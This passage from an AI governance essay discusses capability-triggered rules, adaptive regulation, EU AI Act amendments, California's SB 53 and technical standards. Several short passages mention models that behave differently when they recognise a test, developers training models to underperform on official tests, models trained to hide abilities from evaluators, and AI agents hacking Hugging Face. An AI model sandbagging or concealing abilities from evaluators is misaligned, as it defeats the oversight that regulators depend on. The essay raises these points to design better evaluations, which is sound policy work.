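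Anthropic's proposals contain evidence for and against the charge. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both positions with approval. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. But Anthropic's draft bill would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that provision after its dispute with the Department of War.

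*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. But a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposed it. Legislators could keep the waiting period, drop the limits on other agencies, and exempt developers far behind the frontier.

### Why triggers may not work

Sarma and colleagues warn against relying too much on trip wires, because past AI milestones changed little policy. People tend to get used to each new ability, and officials who promised to reconsider at one milestone can always wait for the next. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, which the heads of several rival companies supported, VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new laws.

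This warning applies mainly to triggers that only require officials to reconsider. Under a conditional rule, legislators have already voted, so the duty begins unless somebody stops it. Legislators may still do so. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to begin, even though the start depended on a date that nobody could dispute.

Tests also stop being useful, often within two years. At the current pace, the time horizon grows about a hundredfold in that time, from 27 hours to 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. A test that stayed useful for two years would need tasks of that length, and models might be able to do them before researchers finished timing people on them. Cotra notes that researchers already have to estimate, rather than measure, how long people take on many of the longest tasks.

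Sarma and colleagues suggest adding new questions every month, generating tests only when they are to be used, and keeping some tests secret. A statute that named a particular benchmark would prevent evaluators from doing this, so legislators should leave the choice of test to an expert office.

Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, so a reassuring score doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

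Uncertainty about the right threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to prevent a climate disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. They expect others to give too little and see no point in giving more themselves. AI developers might behave similarly if nobody knows which ability is the dangerous one. A legal trigger can assure each company that its rivals will face the same duty at the same point, although it can't remove the uncertainty about which ability is dangerous.

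### What does a trigger cost if it never fires?

If the ability never appears, developers never have to perform the duty, but somebody still has to keep looking for it. An office that costs $40 million a year would spend $1 billion over 25 years. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and specialist staff, this kind of monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that give no useful warning. After ten quiet years, legislators will be tempted to cut the budget, possibly just before they need the office. A sceptic would find the expense easier to accept if the same staff also tested medical software and investigated cyberattacks.

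A rule triggered by a capability can change how developers behave before it takes effect. A company whose model was close to the threshold might avoid testing for the ability, or train the model to do badly on the official test. Requiring tests at regular intervals would make testing harder to avoid, and letting evaluators choose tasks without notice would help prevent deliberate poor performance.

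If a rule hasn't been triggered, legislators may also take that as proof that nothing dangerous has happened, when the test may have missed it. An AI regulator could check the test by asking engineers to train a model to hide an ability, then seeing whether the evaluators find it. If the evaluators usually failed, legislators would know not to rely on the trigger.

### What if one side denies that it has fired?

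People who disagree about AI can vote for the same conditional rule, but they will probably still disagree when someone announces that a model has met its trigger. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was becoming "a panic". In November, Mowshowitz read METR's assessment of Anthropic as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Later that month, Naam argued that real work inside AI companies looked nothing like the popular forecasts. If a law's duties had depended on "AI that greatly accelerates AI research", these three would have been unlikely to agree on whether the duties had taken effect.

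The bargain can still work if legislators settle in advance who decides and which evidence counts. Both sides would need some confidence in the panel that decides, so it would help if sceptics and people who expect general AI soon each chose some of its members. Mengesha suggests that companies could put up money that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. That would make their promises more credible but give them another reason to deny that a trigger had been met, so an outsider would have to decide that too.

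Legislators also have to decide whether a developer's duties apply during a dispute. Suppose a developer's court case takes six months. If its duties are suspended until the ruling, the time horizon will grow about threefold in the meantime, and a developer can gain that delay even with a weak case. If the duties apply from the start, a developer that turns out to be right will have borne six months of unnecessary costs.

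Duties such as reporting or better security cost fairly little, so it makes sense for them to begin at once. An order to stop training or withdraw a product could cost a company billions of dollars, so it needs the same quick review by a judge as an emergency shutdown.

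## How can laws and standards change with the evidence?

A capability threshold lets legislators decide in advance what will happen if a model reaches a certain ability. It helps little if the danger is one they didn't list, or if the test stops measuring anything useful. Someone then has to change the rule. Adaptive regulation settles beforehand who may do so, when, and on what evidence.

Sceptics of general AI and people who expect it soon both have reason to want a plan for changing the rules as the evidence changes. Sceptics want duties to shrink if the feared systems never appear, while those who expect them soon want duties to grow faster than a legislature can pass bills.

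### Five tools of revision

A legislature can delegate power by fixing the purpose and limits of a law and letting an agency change the details. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it may adjust a number without checking whether it still measures the right thing. For example, American officials kept raising the export limit for fast computers after buyers had learned to link slower ones together.

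A scheduled review makes officials look at a rule again by a certain date, even if nobody has noticed a problem, and it requires few resources. But officials can write a thorough report that nobody acts on, and the date may be too early or too late. Officials will have almost no evidence about a rule in its first year, but if they wait ten years, the rule may have been useless for most of that time.

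A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The deadline puts more pressure on legislators than a report does, but they may renew the rule with little thought or let it lapse for unrelated reasons. In 2001 the US Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 as Congress fought over the federal budget, and Congress revived it temporarily in November.

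It may be best for AI laws to put sunset clauses on expensive duties but not on the testing staff. If general AI took decades and the whole law expired after five years, the testing staff would disperse long before anybody needed them.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it, while the regulator learns how its rules work on real products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin only four months later, which leaves little time to revise them using what regulators learn from the sandboxes. Participation is also voluntary, so developers with something to hide can stay out.

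Legislators can also tie a duty to the "state of the art", meaning the best methods available at the time, so that the duty changes without an amendment. The 2026 regulation bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If a much better filter appears next year, providers may have to adopt it.

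The requirement to show a result is important because the state of the art in controlling a general AI might be poor. Without it, a company using the best available method would comply with the rule even if that method protected nobody.

### Does planned revision happen?

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that kept old rules in line with new knowledge. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and make a systematic effort to gather evidence for the review. Of 32 candidates, drawn from an earlier survey of agencies, government-wide reforms and suggestions from lawyers and officials, only five qualified.

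The researchers dropped more than half of the candidates, either because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the changes affected only minor requirements. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

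The survey's search was informal and concentrated on health, safety and the environment, so five out of 32 is not a success rate. The survey is also 16 years old. But four presidents in a row, from Carter to Clinton, told agencies to review their existing rules, and only one of those efforts produced a public account of its results.

The best of the five programmes concerns air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on six pollutants every five years from 1980. The agency has usually been late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

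The agency also changed which particles it measured. It first limited all airborne particles because officials were worried about visible smoke. When research linked the harm to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. An AI regulator may likewise need to replace training compute with a better proxy, which is a bigger change than setting a new compute threshold.

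Congress helped by paying for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews of the particle limits. McCray and colleagues think a review date encourages research by itself, since few people will fund studies of a question that officials regard as closed. Reviews still need funding, though. Scientists reviewed the US nutrition standards about every five years until their programme lost its core funding in 1995. Since then, they have done so only when someone could assemble a group of sponsors.

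In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but doesn't license aircraft. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator and others of resisting the board's advice. The board has made well over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. California's SB 53 created no comparable body to investigate AI incidents.

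No agency in the survey had pushed for such a programme; outsiders, usually Congress, imposed it. The agencies' reluctance is understandable, because a company may resent obeying a rule that could soon disappear, a regulator that changes its mind can look weak, and staff who are reviewing old rules can't write new ones at the same time.

Sunset laws have a similarly mixed record. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general one, which required state agencies to justify their existence periodically. About 35 states copied it within a few years, but by 1990 roughly a dozen of them had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and rarely led to the closure of an important agency.

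### Switching before a policy stops working

Setting a date to review a rule doesn't settle what should replace it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan the replacements too, developed for water management in the Rhine Delta, where nobody knows how fast the climate will change.

They call the point at which a policy no longer meets its objectives an adaptation tipping point. The date when this happens is the policy's sell-by date, and it depends on how the future turns out. A dike might be high enough for 60 years if the sea rises slowly and for only 40 if it rises fast. Planners can work with a rough range like this one. The method then has four main steps:

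1. Agree on the objectives and the lowest acceptable performance.
2. List the possible policies, and estimate each one's sell-by date in many different futures.
3. Draw a map, rather like a metro map, of which policies can follow which.
4. Choose the first policy, the indicators to watch ("signposts"), and the values that should prompt a switch ("triggers").

In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners have four alternatives. Policies A and D work for 100 years in every scenario. Policy B lasts only about five years. Policy C works for 100 years in all but one scenario. Planners can choose C if they watch for that scenario and can switch to another policy in time.

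Unlike a list of policies ranked by expected loss, a map like this shows which first steps keep other options open. A cheap policy can be a bad start if it leaves no options for later. But Haasnoot and colleagues applied their method to a simulated version of the planning problem, rather than following a real plan over decades, and they conclude only that the approach deserves further testing.

### A pathway for a frontier AI rule

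The table sketches a pathway for the most capable models. The numbers are invented, and a real legislature would need experts to set them.

| Policy | It stops working when | Indicator to watch | Switch when | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of tests and incidents | Officials hear of dangers too late to prevent harm | Models' success in simulated cyberattacks | One attempt in ten succeeds | Independent testing |
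| Independent testing and stronger security | Evaluators can't tell what a model is able to do | Share of deliberately hidden abilities that evaluators find | The share falls below 80% | Waiting periods and permission |
| Waiting periods and permission | The burden outweighs the danger | Dangerous abilities found in new models by reliable tests | None for three years | Reporting |

Each switch has to begin early enough for the next policy to be ready:

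latest safe start = earliest plausible sell-by date − time needed to prepare

Suppose experts think reporting could become inadequate in 18 months at the earliest, and independent testing takes 12 months to set up. The government would then have to start preparing within 6 months, even if most experts expect reporting to be enough for ten years. If setting up the tests took only 3 months, the government could wait 15 months.

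Someone who thinks general AI is impossible can expect to move only a short way through this map, while someone who thinks it will arrive in 2028 can expect to reach the third row quickly. They can still agree on the first policy and on how to move back. But they might disagree about where to start, because AI agents have already broken into real companies' computers. A legislature that drew this map in December 2026 might find that models had already met the first trigger.

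The comparison with water management is imperfect because the sea rises gradually and anyone can measure it, whereas a model may gain several abilities at once, including some that tests miss. A licensing office may also find reasons to keep its powers, so the rules for returning from licensing to reporting would need to be as binding as those for introducing licensing.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends a similar combination of triggers and regular reviews for public bodies that use AI, but hasn't tested it. Xavier wants the arrangements to work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, and suggests reviewing them every three or six months. Most legislatures revise laws much less often, so another body would need the power to act on the results.

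### What can the European Commission change alone?

The EU's AI Act combines several of these tools. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, can change some parts of the Act through delegated acts. The rest can change only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass an amending law. The Act's *Article 112* sets out when the Commission must review each part.

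| Part of the Act | Who can change it | When the Commission must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list | The Commission, within eight fixed areas | Every year |
| The eight areas | Parliament and Council | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council | Every year |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | The Commission | In the general review |
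| Human oversight and other core duties | Parliament and Council | In the general review, by August 2029, then every four years |

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use falls within one of the eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as those already listed. AI research inside a company fits none of the eight areas. If general AI arrived next year and its developer used it only to build a successor, the Commission could not add that use to the list on its own. It could lower the compute threshold to cover more general-purpose models, but the Act would still impose no high-risk duties for this use.

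Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by the Commission within three months, or six if they extend the deadline, and either can revoke the Commission's powers to adopt such acts at any time. Most of these powers last for five years from August 2024. Unlike powers with a sunset clause, they then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

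### The first annual review

The European Commission published its first yearly review of the banned practices and high-risk uses in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the national governments consulted thought it too early to change either list. When the Commission consulted them, the bans had applied for only a few months, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk duties hadn't begun.

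The Commission also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. Almost half lay outside the Act or came under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. From these it identified one probable gap in the bans: AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. It marked several other subjects for further monitoring, including chatbots that offer emotional support.

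The incident data stopped at the end of May 2025, a year before the review came out. One government had suggested banning AI designed to create or spread harmful software. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk. It had gathered its evidence before AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

The Commission also excluded hypothetical incidents. That is sensible when deciding whether to ban a product people already use. But if general AI is close, a review of past harm alone will miss its most serious dangers until they have happened. A second list, based on what models can do in tests, would help. It would be useful even if general AI never arrived, since fraud and cyberattack tools often show up in tests first.

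### What the 2026 amendments revealed

The largest changes to the Act came through an ordinary amending law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The European Parliament (2026) voted on its own amendments in March, two months before the annual review appeared, so the review probably didn't start the process.

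The law loosened some rules and tightened others. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists delays of 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and an increase in banned practices from eight to ten. Both new bans concern sexual images, the gap the review had identified, and took effect on 2 December 2026.

The delay happened because technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the duties were late, not because of how capable AI had become. The Commission first proposed that companies would have six months to comply with the duties for stand-alone systems once it confirmed that the standards and other help were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and kept 2 December 2027 as a fixed date.

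A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it can delay the duties longer than necessary. If the standards were ready on 1 March 2027, the original plan would have started the duties on 1 September, three months earlier than the final law. If the standards were late again, the duties would start without them under either version, unless legislators agreed to another delay.

The 16-month delay will also have a lasting effect because it will exempt more systems. A high-risk system that first goes on sale before the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products that change often will lose the exemption sooner, but a hiring program that stays the same could keep it for years.

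A small addition to the law allows for kinds of AI that nobody has predicted. The law lists the kinds of AI that an official assessment body can be approved to check, and the last category is for "other emerging AI technologies" that fit nowhere else. The Commission can add new categories later.

### SB 53's annual review

California's legislature gave officials much less freedom. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definitions contain the compute threshold and the revenue test. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to adopt them.

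Earlier proposals went further. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required an agency to update the bill's main definition every year by binding regulation. A draft of SB 53 gave the state attorney general a similar power. As the California Assembly's *SB 53* explains, legislators replaced this power with the advisory report to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

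The expert report that inspired the law, quoted in *From Veto to Victory* by the law firm BCLP, said that thresholds should be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". The legislature can ignore the annual review's recommendations, so BCLP is too optimistic in saying that the review ensures the law stays current.

The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition as far as this suits the law's purposes. Its instructions to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training also make computing power likely to remain the main test. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed by August, and no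 draft seems to have appeared by early December.

The review covers only those three definitions, not the definition of a "critical safety incident", even though state officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet that definition. The department can't close that gap by recommending a lower compute threshold. Its first recommendations are also due the same day the state's duty to publish annual incident summaries begins, so it will probably have to write them without a summary.

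Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions, including which companies the law covers, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The legislature could make the review more useful by adding the incident definition and promising to vote on the recommendations within, say, 90 days. Sceptics could accept this because legislators would be just as free to narrow the law.

### How long do technical standards take?

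Many laws leave the technical detail to standards bodies. ISO, which publishes many of the main international standards, usually takes about three years to develop one and reviews each at least every five years. Its standard for AI terminology came out a few months before ChatGPT, so a regular review might not begin until 2027.

The process is slow partly because it requires wide agreement. An ISO draft normally passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating national members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A standard that passes has a good chance of being acceptable in many countries.

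In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the main standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. More than 14 months after that deadline, the EU law amending the Act still cited the delay in these standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. Companies want the standards because a system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Without them, each company must decide for itself what "effective" human oversight means, for example, without knowing whether an inspector will agree.

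The standards could be out of date by the time they are published. If experts began drafting in 2023 and finished in 2027, they would have started in the year GPT-4 came out. They can keep revising a draft, but every large change requires more negotiation. A standard that describes the result a company must achieve should last longer than one that prescribes a method, because the result matters whichever kind of AI the company uses.

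### What does a faster code give up?

For general-purpose models, the EU also used a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their legal duties. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They began in autumn 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months late but far sooner than a standards body would normally have finished.

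The code needed less agreement than a standard because national delegations didn't have to approve the text by a large majority. A country or company that disliked it therefore had fewer ways to stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

It also has less legal force. The 2026 amending law describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of compliance. To show that it meets its duties, a developer can still cite a code that the Commission has judged adequate. But the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, on the ground that documents with so little force didn't need such approval.

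A code is a reasonable choice for subjects that change every few months, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. If general AI never arrives, the drafters can drop the chapters that proved unnecessary. A standard suits methods that change slowly, such as keeping records, better than a code does. Neither can stop a developer determined to take risks, so the basic duties still need to be in the law.

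### Legal certainty and capture

Rules that keep changing are harder to obey. The EU published its delay on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. The law firm Garrigues calls this "the very last minute" in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. A company that had spent heavily to be ready in August gained little over a rival that had gambled on a delay. If this happens often, companies will sensibly stop preparing.

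Legislators can reduce uncertainty for companies by limiting how a rule may change. They might let an agency move a compute threshold once a year, by no more than a factor of three, with six months' notice. A developer planning a training run could then calculate the strictest rule it might face. The agency would need a separate emergency power for dangers that couldn't wait, and companies would have to accept some uncertainty about when it would be used.

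Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. A large AI company can send lawyers to every review, while a charity may manage only one. The Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Even so, most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any of the bans or the high-risk uses.

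California's technology department reserves the right to publish all the comments it receives with the commenters' names, which would help outsiders see who asked for what. It would also help to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide, as all five programmes that McCray and colleagues found did, because a company would then find it harder to influence both.

### Can an American agency be given this much power?

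Under American law, Congress can hand decisions to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is lenient, and the Supreme Court last struck down a federal law under it in 1935. Two recent decisions matter more for AI. In 2022 the court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

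An agency that stretched an old law to cover general AI could therefore easily lose in court. It would have a stronger case if Congress had explicitly authorized it to redefine "frontier model" and specified for what purpose and within what limits.

Congress can't simply copy the EU's system of control either. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber of Congress may not veto an agency's decision. To overturn a regulation, both chambers have to pass a resolution, and then either the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. American legislators therefore find it harder to take back power they have delegated, which gives them a reason to delegate less.

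In the 1990s Congress let an independent commission draw up lists of military bases to close. Once the president approved a list, it took effect unless Congress passed a law rejecting the whole list. Legislators could similarly let an expert panel update AI definitions, with each update taking effect unless they voted it down. SB 53 is a state law, so whether it could use this method would depend on California's constitution. California courts generally allow delegation if the legislature settles the basic policy and provides adequate standards.

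A federal regulation that refers to an outside standard can normally incorporate only one particular edition, so the agency has to act again to adopt each new one. This prevents a private body from changing the law without notice, but it also leaves old editions in force.

### Revisions that only go one way

The American air pollution reviews both tightened and relaxed limits. The EU's 2026 amendments to its rules also did both, if bans and duties count equally. The evidence therefore doesn't show a general pattern of officials adding duties whenever something goes wrong and never removing them, as a sceptic may fear. Nor does it show a general pattern of companies weakening the rules at every review, as someone who expects general AI soon may fear.

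Some clauses can still make the rules easier to change in one direction than the other. The Commission can add a use to the EU's high-risk list if the use is as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it won't lower the overall level of protection. If general AI never arrives and many uses prove harmless, the list could be slow to shrink. Changes to the start dates have instead loosened the rules, since legislators have so far only postponed the high-risk duties.

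Legislators can make revision more even-handed by stating in advance what evidence would justify relaxing or tightening a rule. Both sides would then have to name their evidence before they knew which side it would help. For a reporting duty, legislators might agree to raise the compute threshold if three years of reliable tests found nothing dangerous in the smaller models it covered, and to lower it if a model below the threshold helped someone carry out a serious attack.
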